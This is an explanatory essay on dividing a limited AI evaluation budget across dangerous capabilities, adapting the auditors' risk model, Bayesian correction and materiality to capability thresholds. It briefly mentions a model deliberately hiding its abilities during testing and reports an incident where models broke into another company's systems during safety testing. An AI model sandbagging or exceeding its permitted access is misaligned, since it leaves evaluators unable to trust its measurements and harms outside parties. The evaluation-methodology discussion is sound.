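# Allocating a limited AI evaluation budget with audit risk planning

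## Why can evaluators not test every capability thoroughly?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most are large language models, which companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train on huge amounts of text and code. A model learns to write software, discuss virology and operate a web browser through training, without anyone programming in each ability, so its developer has to find out afterwards how well it does each of these things. Developers do this with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do in ordinary use.

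Developers run capability tests themselves and also invite outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the nonprofit METR. They worry most about a fairly short list of abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names cyberattack, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. In each area, a developer or regulator may set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a different release decision.

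A false positive credits the model with a dangerous ability it lacks, so the developer delays the release or adds a filter that blocks harmless biology questions. A false negative misses a real ability, so the developer releases the model without the safeguards it needs. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats a false negative as far worse than a false positive, because the potential harm is a catastrophe. How much a developer can fix afterwards depends on how it released the model. METR (2026), drawing lessons from a large biology trial, points out that the developer of a closed model can still tighten its safeguards if a later study finds a problem. A developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them.

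The errors also tend to be underestimates of a model's ability, which are the more harmful kind. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing power and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and it is rarely complete. SecureBio therefore treats scores as lower bounds, because a motivated user with time to spare can probably get more out of a model than a standard test did. Some scores are too high instead, as when test answers have leaked into the training data and the model has memorised them. But when a model fails a dangerous task, the tester has to work out whether the model lacks the ability, the elicitation was poor, or the model was hiding what it can do. This takes effort for every capability on the list.

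### The main kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation to run is the question set, a fixed list of questions with known answers that a program asks the model and grades. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation prices, reports that running one model through the 42 scenarios of HELM, a broad set from Stanford, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees in 2022. Writing good questions costs more. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, on troubleshooting in virus laboratories, cost $0.4 million and the biology set LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Evaluators can reuse the questions on each new model until models answer nearly all of them correctly, which happens fast. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialties. While models still did worse than experts, a poor score helped rule out a danger,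 but a high score is much weaker evidence that a danger exists, because answering a laboratory question is different from getting a beginner through the procedure.

Agent tasks come closer to real work. The model receives a goal and tools, such as a command line or a browser, and a program called the scaffold carries out its commands and returns the results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers to replicate from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each, and graded the attempts against 8,316 criteria. Writing the criteria for a single paper took several weeks and required help from one of its authors. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the team used another model to do the grading.

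The main cost of running agent tasks is tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that developers charge for. AISI's *Optimal stopping* mentions frontier evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens. Test materials can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder cybersecurity test built on software flaws that nobody has made public. One such flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

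In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model by hand over many turns, looking for rare knowledge or ways around its refusals. This mainly takes expert time, and it depends on what the developer lets the experts see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to the model's written reasoning helps testers tell a refusal from a real lack of ability. It also argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new methods, build their own scaffolds or repeat a failed test.

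Human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not, are the most convincing kind of test but also the slowest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines "uplift", as used in AI safety, as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models and 76 had only the internet. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. Three core tasks modelled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five without it.

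According to METR, that trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but so few participants finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It covered one danger, novices in a laboratory, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. Evaluators also can't assume that a cheaper study would have produced the same result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on computer-based biology tasks, models let novices outperform people with only the internet, and even experts. An evaluator who could afford only one of these two studies would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

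### What the tests cost

The fullest public accounts of evaluation costs concern agent tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than two dollars a run, to test 9 models on 9 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, but provide no direct evidence about cyberattack or weapons capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues left cybersecurity for a later version.

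Some tests cost far more than others. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the prices below for running one model through each test once. Prices for the first three tests vary with the model, scaffold and token budget, while the price of RE-Bench varies with the number of processors used, from one to six.

| Test | What one pass covers | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
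| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering tasks | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers to replicate | about $9,500 |

Most of the PaperBench total is $8,000 in fees for running o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 20 papers at $400 each. Grading adds $66 a paper, and the rest is processor rental. The total would be different for a current model.

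All these prices cover only one run of each task, and a model's results vary between runs. On τ-bench, the customer-service test from which the airline tasks come, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed in all eight runs. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of evaluating a single agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. Tests for dangerous capabilities also need repeated runs because one success in several hundred attempts may be the finding that matters, and a single run will probably miss it.

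A company that has spent $50 million or more on training a model can afford such sums. University groups and public institutes often can't, and cost influences what they study. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one researcher describes a fully developed $300,000 study of people using AI that fell through after a grant was lost. Another says computational work costs less than $1,000 a paper.

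Developers are more often short of time and people. METR says the main barrier to further uplift trials is talent, not cost, and that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. Outside evaluators work in the same period. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had, often through one rate-limited connection shared with other testers.

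Access has widened since then, at least for a few organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the arrangement weaker than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Earlier and deeper access should give evaluators more time, but they still cannot complete an eight-week trial in a two-week gap.

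### Why the combinations outrun any budget

Even a generous budget would not cover exhaustive testing, because evaluators always test a model in a particular language, with a particular scaffold and amount of computing, and changing any of these can change the result. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation test, one model and scaffold reached 40% accuracy for $1,577, while another pair reached 42% for $171. In a separate comparison of agent setups, costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33. The amount of computing also matters. AISI built a simulated network attack that no model it tested could complete with fewer than 30 million tokens.

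A model also changes throughout training, so testing earlier versions as well as the final one multiplies the work again. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

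Suppose an evaluator wants to check 8 capabilities with 4 tool setups, in 10 languages and at 3 computing budgets. That makes 960 combinations for one version of one model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 passes of an agent through a benchmark, or roughly $190 each. At that price, trying every combination once would cost about $182,000, and trying each eight times would cost nearly $1.5 million. At PaperBench's price, trying each once would cost about $9.1 million. Even then, the evaluator would test each combination on only a sample of the prompts that someone might write.

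*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs from the leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues, which has kept growing. The runs cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but only 9 of the models appear on every benchmark. Many combinations are missing because agent tests are expensive.

Researchers have cut the computing needed for question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. For agent tasks, the reduction is only 2 to 3.5 times, and there is no general method for tests in which the agent must train its own models. Safety evaluators also need more than a correct ranking, since the second-best model may be dangerous too. AISI's program optstop stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or has settled. In trials on public benchmarks, it avoided 57% to 97% of the planned runs. However, it requires extra data when a model's estimated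 success rate falls below 1%, so it reduces testing least for the rare successes that matter most in safety work.

### The allocation problem

Evaluators therefore have to choose, and it helps to write the choice down. An evaluator has a fixed budget *B* and a list of capabilities. For each capability *i* there is a probability *p*ᵢ that the model has it, a harm *s*ᵢ that would follow if the model had it and the tests missed it, and a cost *c*ᵢ for one unit of testing. If the evaluator buys *n*ᵢ units, the tests will still miss a capability that is present with some probability *m*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), which ought to fall as *n*ᵢ rises. The task is to choose the amounts of testing that make the expected harm from missed capabilities,

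Σ *p*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ),

as small as possible while the total cost, Σ *c*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ, stays within *B*.

Capabilities differ in their stakes, their prior probability, the resources needed to test them and how well tests work on them, so an even split of the budget is hard to justify. A missed ability to help build a pathogen could do far more harm than a missed ability to write persuasive advertising, and a unit of testing may take a few dollars of tokens in one area and a month of a virologist's time in another. The budget includes money, expert hours and days of access, and evaluators can only partly convert one into another. The probabilities are the least certain inputs. Before testing, *p*ᵢ is a judgement based on earlier models, related scores and expert opinion, and evaluators seldom know *m*ᵢ precisely either.

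*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) addresses a related problem, finding harmful failures in AI agents. The method fixes in advance how bad each failure would be, updates the estimated chance of failure as results arrive, and uses both to pick the next trial. It helps most when budgets are tight. The paper also cautions that a scenario that received few trials is unexamined and should not be taken as verified safe, which applies whenever effort is divided unevenly.

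Financial auditors work under the same constraint, since they cannot check every transaction but must still give an opinion on the whole set of accounts. Their standard methods for deciding where to look hardest weigh how likely an error is, how much it would matter and how likely their own tests are to miss it. These three factors correspond closely to *p*, *s* and *m*.

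## How do financial auditors decide where to look hardest?

Financial auditors look for material misstatements, which are errors or frauds serious enough to change a reasonable reader's decision. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, allows auditors some uncertainty because they have to weigh the time and cost of examining everything against the harm of a wrong conclusion. Auditors use the audit risk model to decide how much uncertainty to accept in each part of the accounts.

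### The audit risk model

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. In practice, this means giving a clean opinion on bad accounts, after which nobody has a reason to look again. Wrongly concluding that sound accounts are misstated is also a mistake, but it does not count as audit risk. The PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, an earlier standard that the board replaced in 2010, explains that an auditor who wrongly suspects an error will do more work, which ordinarily leads to the right conclusion.

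Auditors assess risk separately for each assertion, a claim management makes through the accounts, such as that the inventory exists or is valued correctly. Audit risk for an assertion has three components.

Inherent risk is how prone an assertion is to material misstatement before the auditor considers any controls. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, compares a financial institution that holds billions of dollars in securities with a manufacturer of concrete expressway supports that each weigh at least two tons. Unguarded securities would soon be stolen, but the supports need no guard. The supports can carry more risk for valuation, however, because the securities have published prices, while the supports contain steel bought by the kilogram in Deutsche marks. To value that steel, the firm must convert units and currencies, then add freight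 and duty.

Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls, such as locked vaults and approval rules, will fail to prevent a material misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a material misstatement that exists. The usual formula multiplies the three:

AR = IR × CR × DR

AR is audit risk, IR inherent risk, CR control risk and DR detection risk. AS 1101 does not give this formula and describes audit risk only as a "function" of its components. The auditor decides how much audit risk is acceptable, assesses the first two components, and solves for the third:

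DR = AR / (IR × CR)

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and thinks a company's controls catch about half of all material errors. If inherent risk is 80% for cash, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If inherent risk is 20% for coal, detection risk can be as high as 50%. The auditor therefore needs much stronger evidence about the cash.

Inherent and control risk exist whether or not anyone audits the company, so the auditor can only assess them. Detection risk is the one component the auditor controls, through the nature, timing and extent of the tests. To change their nature, the auditor might write to customers to confirm what they owe instead of comparing this year's total with last year's. To change the timing, the auditor might test closer to the end of the financial year, and to change the extent, the auditor tests more or fewer items. The auditor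 can also assign more experienced staff to a risky area.

In the allocation problem for AI evaluators, IR × CR corresponds to *p*, the probability that a capability is present, and DR corresponds to *m*, the probability that the tests miss it. But an auditor sets an acceptable risk and works out how much testing it requires, while an evaluator has a fixed budget and must accept the risk that remains.

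### Where the formula came from

*The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008) traces the model to a 1972 article by Robert Elliott and John Rogers. At the time, auditors who used statistics usually planned their samples around the risk of rejecting correct accounts. Elliott and Rogers argued that the critical risk was accepting incorrect ones. They proposed that an auditor could accept more of this risk in a sampling test, and so use a smaller sample, when the company had good controls or when other audit procedures checked the same accounts.

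The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which set US auditing standards at the time, adopted the idea that same year. Its 1981 formula multiplied the risks that internal controls, analytical review and detailed tests would each miss an error. The AICPA fixed inherent risk at 100%, reasoning that it was hard and potentially costly to quantify and that 100% was a cautious assumption. In 1983 the AICPA made inherent risk a separate factor and merged the risks for analytical review and detailed tests into detection risk, which produced the three-factor formula.

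### Splitting detection risk in two

An appendix to AS 2315 still uses a longer version, which helps an auditor who has several kinds of test to choose from:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD, so TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

AR here is the allowable risk that an error as large as the tolerable misstatement remains undetected after all the audit work. The tolerable misstatement is the largest error the auditor can accept in that account. IR and CR have the same meanings as before. AP is the risk that analytical procedures and other relevant tests miss such an error, given that it occurred and got past the controls. Analytical procedures compare the company's figures with what the auditor would expect from earlier years, budgets or the rest of the industry. TD is the allowable risk that the test of details, in which the auditor checks individual items, leads the auditor to accept an account containing such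 an error after everything else has missed it.

Take an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%. If controls would miss half of such errors and analytical procedures would miss 30% of those that remain, TD is 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. The detailed test can be fairly light, because the auditor already has other evidence. If the auditor gives no credit to the controls or to the analytical procedures, both are at 100% and TD falls to 5%. The detailed test then has to provide all the assurance. The PCAOB gives these values, rounded down, for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%:

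| Control risk | AP = 10% | AP = 30% | AP = 50% | AP = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No test | No test | No test | 50% |
| 30% | No test | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | No test | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

"No test" means that the other factors already bring the product down to 5% or less, so the planned test of details may be unnecessary. But under the earlier standard, auditors could not skip testing an account that might contain a material error solely because they had assessed its inherent and control risks as low, no matter how low.

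Auditors can also use the formula to compare plans. The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide for practitioners, describes an auditor testing the money that customers owe a company. The auditor puts the risk that controls fail at 30% and the risk that analytical review fails at 80%, which allows a TD of 21%. An extra analytical procedure would lower the 80% to 60% and raise the allowable TD to about 27%. The auditor can then weigh the saving on the detailed test against the cost of the extra procedure. An AI evaluator faces much the same decision when considering whether a cheap question set could replace some expensive agent runs.

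The inputs are rough. The same guide suggests 10% to 40% for analytical procedures the auditor judges very effective and 30% to 60% for moderately effective ones, so 35% could belong to either group. The AICPA cautions that the result is only a general indication of what would be appropriate compared with other possible plans.

### Problems with multiplying the risks

The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete formula, because other factors can also affect the size of each risk. Some of the model's problems come from what it leaves out, and others from how auditors estimate its inputs.

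The best-known criticism is that the components often affect one another, although AS 2315 calls them "independent risks". Suppose two tests each miss 30% of material errors. Both tests will miss 9% of the errors if their failures are unrelated, but 30% if they miss the same ones.

Multiplying the risks is correct even when the safeguards are not independent, as long as each factor is the risk of a miss given that every earlier safeguard has failed. AS 2315 defines AP and TD this way. An auditor who follows these definitions has to ask how well a test would catch the errors that get past the controls, which may be the best-hidden ones. Judging each safeguard on its own and multiplying the results is much easier, but it understates the risk when the safeguards tend to fail together.

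Inherent and control risk are particularly hard to separate because some controls prevent errors rather than just detecting them. In 1983 the accounting researchers Barry Cushing and James Loebbecke proposed defining inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the controls. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, illustrates the difficulty with gun checks at Kansas City International Airport. A security worker might be able to estimate the chance that a departing plane has a gun on board, but can't know how many passengers would carry guns if there were no checks, having never seen the airport without them. Passengers also behave differently because they expect to be searched, so even if both risks could be estimated, multiplying them may not give the right answer. Kinney preferred to assess the combined risk directly.

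Leslie also wanted to assess inherent risk and preventive controls together, and detective controls separately. But he rejected the idea, which he inferred from Cushing and Loebbecke's article, that auditors should assume high inherent risk wherever controls are weak. A yard full of two-ton concrete supports needs few controls, so an auditor who treated missing controls there as a warning sign would waste effort.

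Experienced auditors do seem to link inherent risk and control risk. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess both risks in eight cases that varied in four inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. The two assessments were positively correlated. Kinney worried about double counting. When the formula had no separate term for inherent risk, many auditors had allowed for it in their figure for controls. If they kept that figure and then multiplied it by an inherent risk below 100%, they would count the same lower inherent risk twice and test too little.

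Wrongly assuming independence can also lead to too much testing. *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence* (Srivastava, 1995) describes a case where letters to customers give 0.9 support to each of two claims, that the customers' debts exist and that the company has valued them correctly. An auditor who treats these as separate pieces of evidence gets 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, for both claims together. But both come from the same letters, and Srivastava calculates that the combined support should stay at 0.9.

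Auditors also face nonsampling risk, the risk that a test misses an error for reasons that a larger sample would not fix. The auditor may choose an unsuitable procedure or fail to recognise an error in a document. For instance, confirming the debts that a company has recorded will never reveal the ones it left out. The appendix to AS 2315 assumes that this risk is negligible because audit firms have quality controls, and the standard's main text (in the version that applies until 15 December 2026) says that planning and supervision can make it so. If the assumption is wrong, the calculated TD may be unattainable. If there is a 10% chance that the procedure cannot reveal the error, no sample can reduce the risk of missing it below 10%, even when the formula calls for 5%. Nonsampling risk matters a great deal for AI evaluation because poor elicitation can make every run of a test fail in the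 same way.

The formula also covers only one assertion or account at a time. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* notes that auditors have to use professional judgement to combine the results into a conclusion about the accounts as a whole.

### What a clean test leaves behind

Even with perfect inputs, the product is easy to misread. It gives the probability, before testing, that an account is wrong and the audit will miss the error. Readers of the audit report instead want to know how likely an account is to be wrong given that it passed.

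If 50 of 100 accounts contain a material error and a test has a detection risk of 10%, the test catches 45 of the bad accounts and misses 5. The missed accounts are 5% of the original 100, which is the product 0.5 × 0.1. But if sound accounts always pass, 55 accounts pass in total, and 5 of those contain an error. The probability of error after a clean test is therefore 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

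This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Let *p* be the probability that an account contains a material error when the auditor starts testing, and *d* the detection risk. If sound accounts always pass, the probability of error after a clean test is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + 1 − *p*).

To bring this down to a target *t*, the auditor needs a detection risk of

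*d* = *t* × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *t*)).

With *p* at 50% and a target of 5%, *d* has to be 5.26%, whereas the simple product would allow 10%.

When errors are rare, the difference hardly matters. If *p* is 5% and *d* is 50%, the product is 2.5% and Bayes' rule gives about 2.6%. As the prior probability (the estimate before testing) rises, the two results move apart. Leslie calculated both for a case in which controls and tests together had a 3% chance of missing a material error:

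| Prior probability of error | Simple product | Probability of error after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 21% |
| 99% | 2.97% | 75% |
| 100% | 3% | 100% |

In the last row, the auditor is certain that there is an error, so a clean result can only mean that the tests missed it. Such a result can't lower the probability of an error, however good the tests are.

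This is awkward for the standard formula, because auditors routinely set inherent and control risk at the "maximum" of 100%. Taken literally, setting both at 100% would mean that the account is certainly wrong, and no clean test could justify a clean opinion. The word had a more practical meaning in the earlier PCAOB standard, under which auditors were to assess inherent risk at the maximum whenever a proper assessment would take more effort than it saved in testing. Setting a risk at 100% therefore means planning the tests without relying on that factor to reduce the chance of error.

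Some researchers concluded that audit risks are not ordinary probabilities. They turned to the theory of belief functions (Dempster–Shafer theory), in which the "plausibility" of a claim measures how little evidence there is against it. Before doing any work, an auditor may have no evidence against a material error, so its plausibility is 100%, even if there is no sign of an error. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* describes work showing that each factor in the AICPA formula can be read as a plausibility. This reading makes sense of "maximum" risk, but it does not show how often accounts that pass turn out to be wrong.

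Canadian researchers preferred to keep probabilities and correct the formula. In 1980 a study group of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants recommended a version based on Bayes' rule. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) describes two established approaches, this one and the simple product used in the United States and Britain. Leslie thought the American formula gave auditors too much credit when inherent risk was low and failed to protect them when it was high. In one of his examples, with an inherent risk of 25%, the American formula required no detailed test, but the Canadian version still did. When the prior probability of error was 75%, the Canadian version required a sample more than twice as large as the American one.

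The Canadian formula is also simplified. It assumes that sound accounts always pass, but Kinney pointed out that they sometimes fail. If a tenth of the sound accounts in the example of 100 failed the test, only 45 sound accounts would pass, and the 5 bad accounts would make up 10% of those that passed. Kinney also noted that when a company's controls catch and correct an error, the account becomes sound and should be counted with the other sound accounts. In Leslie's case with a 25% prior, counting it that way is enough to reduce the final risk from 0.99% to 0.80%.

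Both formulas also assume that an account is either free of error or wrong by exactly a material amount. Real errors come in all sizes, and Leslie showed how much this could matter with an example he admitted was unrealistic. If an account is equally likely to be wrong by one dollar more or one dollar less than the material amount, sampling can barely distinguish the two cases, so the probability of a material error stays at almost 50% after a clean result. Kinney doubted that a more detailed model would change sample sizes much, and thought the imprecision of auditors' own estimates might matter more.

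### A planning aid

Kinney accepted most of the mathematical criticism but still defended the formula because it shows auditors which factors matter in planning and whether each one calls for more or less testing. He also knew of no evidence that auditors who did without it tested more thoroughly, and had heard of a firm that rejected it because the samples came out too large. As for high priors, he argued that an auditor who strongly expected a material error would probably estimate its size or have the company correct its books instead of running a pass-or-fail test.

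Leslie was not satisfied with this sort of defence, and argued that auditors should plan with a model consistent with the one they use to judge the evidence afterwards. Otherwise an auditor can carry out the plan in full, find nothing, and assume that the risk is at the intended 5% when it is much higher. He also reported that members of an AICPA task force feared that, in a competitive market, auditors would use low inherent risk as a reason to do less work.

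Studies give mixed evidence on whether auditors follow the model in practice. Prinsloo describes a 1984 experiment by James Jiambalvo and William Waller in which the detailed testing risk that auditors chose by intuition did not closely match the figure that the formula produced from their own estimates of the other risks. But in *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing*, Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen examined working papers from a Big Four accounting firm and found that early risk assessments did influence the tests that auditors planned. Auditors may therefore respond to risk in roughly the way the model recommends without doing the multiplication.

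Prinsloo concludes that auditors should use the audit risk model only for planning. This is also the safest way for AI evaluators to use it. An evaluator can reasonably use the product of the risks to decide that one capability needs a much lower detection risk than another. But if the tests find nothing, the evaluator has to use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the AI model still has the capability. The correction to the product is largest for the capabilities that the evaluator most expected to find.

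The plan can also change during the audit. If a sample contains more errors than the auditor expected from the risk assessments, the PCAOB requires the auditor to revise those assessments and consider changing other tests that relied on them. For example, many errors in the amounts customers owe may cast doubt on the controls over sales, and the auditor may then need to test the sales figures more thoroughly too.

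## Which capabilities matter enough to test hard?

The audit risk formula gives the chance of missing a material error, so auditors must first decide how large an error has to be to count as material. They judge this from the point of view of the people who rely on the accounts.

### How auditors set materiality

In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The PCAOB's *Consideration of Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010) applies this test to planning. The auditor considers the company's earnings and other circumstances, then sets a materiality level for the accounts as a whole. The level has to be a specific amount of money because the auditor can't calculate a sample size from a phrase such as "a serious error".

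Suppose a company has a profit of $20 million and its auditor sets overall materiality at $1 million. If the auditor looked only for errors of $1 million or more in each account, four accounts could each be overstated by $900,000 and pass, though the total error would be $3.6 million. Auditors therefore set a lower figure for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, so that the errors they miss or leave uncorrected are unlikely to add up to a material amount. Here it might be $400,000. Some accounts also need their own lower materiality level because investors care about smaller errors there. One example is business between a company and its directors, which may involve a conflict of interest.

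Auditors also keep a running list of the errors they find, but they can leave out clearly trivial ones. Under the PCAOB's *Evaluating Audit Results* (2010), a clearly trivial error is far smaller than the materiality level, not just below it, and would not matter even when combined with others, whether judged by size, nature or circumstances. If there is any doubt, auditors list the error. When the total approaches the materiality level, the auditor has to do more testing or get the company to correct its books, since there are probably other undiscovered errors.

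A small error can still be material because of its nature. An illegal payment of a few thousand dollars may lead to a large fine or the loss of a major customer. A small but deliberate misstatement by a senior manager casts doubt on everything else that manager has told the auditor.

### From misstatements to capability gaps

For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of a misstatement is a gap between a model's measured and true capability. The gap is material if knowing about it would change a decision about safeguards or release. A model might score 60% on competition mathematics when it could solve 90% of the problems, and the gap would be immaterial because no safeguard depends on it. But an error of five percentage points on a test of virus-making skills could be material if it hides that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

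Capability thresholds serve as materiality levels. The equivalent of tolerable misstatement is a tolerable gap, the largest underestimate in one area that would not change the decision. A capability is clearly trivial only if complete mastery of it would not change any decision, either alone or combined with the model's other abilities. Writing limericks probably qualifies, but operating a computer does not, because many harmful tasks require it.

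Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach. DeepMind repeats the full assessment of an updated model if its capabilities have increased materially and the increase could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. DeepMind also considers what other public models can do, because releasing a model adds less risk if an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is already available. This resembles the "total mix" test, in which a fact matters less to investors who already know most of it.

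An auditor sets materiality with outside investors in mind, and the company under audit has no say in it. AI developers, however, write their own thresholds and usually decide whether their models have crossed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and proposes that third parties eventually decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

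### Which thresholds are usable?

To plan tests around a threshold, an evaluator needs to know what ability counts, what decision depends on it and how to tell when a model has it. The three leading developers' thresholds vary a lot in these respects.

Anthropic's clearest threshold is for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest earlier rate over at least three model generations, and automation is a plausible main cause. Google DeepMind has a similar level for a model that can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. Its lower level for AI research gives no figure and only requires progress to be "substantially accelerating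 from historical rates".

A figure doesn't end all disagreement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic judged that it had not crossed its threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Anthropic also points out in its policy that faster research is not quite the same as faster progress, but both sides at least know that they are arguing about a factor of two.

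Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. These definitions describe quite precisely who the attackers are and what expertise they lack, but Anthropic says it can't yet say in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

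OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it could open up unprecedented ones. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under that version, OpenAI will not deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, and a Critical model needs them even during development. The levels are described more concretely for each area. For example, a model is High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

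Google DeepMind's levels for misuse are much harder to apply. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cybersecurity level uses the same phrase. An evaluator cannot tell how much additional harm is enough, or which test result would indicate it. DeepMind partly makes up for this with alert thresholds, which are designed to give a warning before a model reaches the level. In April 2026 it also added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but notes that DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

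The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which all three companies have signed, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Signatories must define their own measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what the model can do now. They must also leave a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation. The Code therefore sets criteria for a good materiality level but not the level itself. The EU AI Act does set a numerical threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call training compute a coarse measure whose link to capability weakens as training methods improve. Training compute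 can help decide which models need testing, but not which of their capabilities to test.

| Source | Threshold | Usable as a materiality level? |
|---|---|---|
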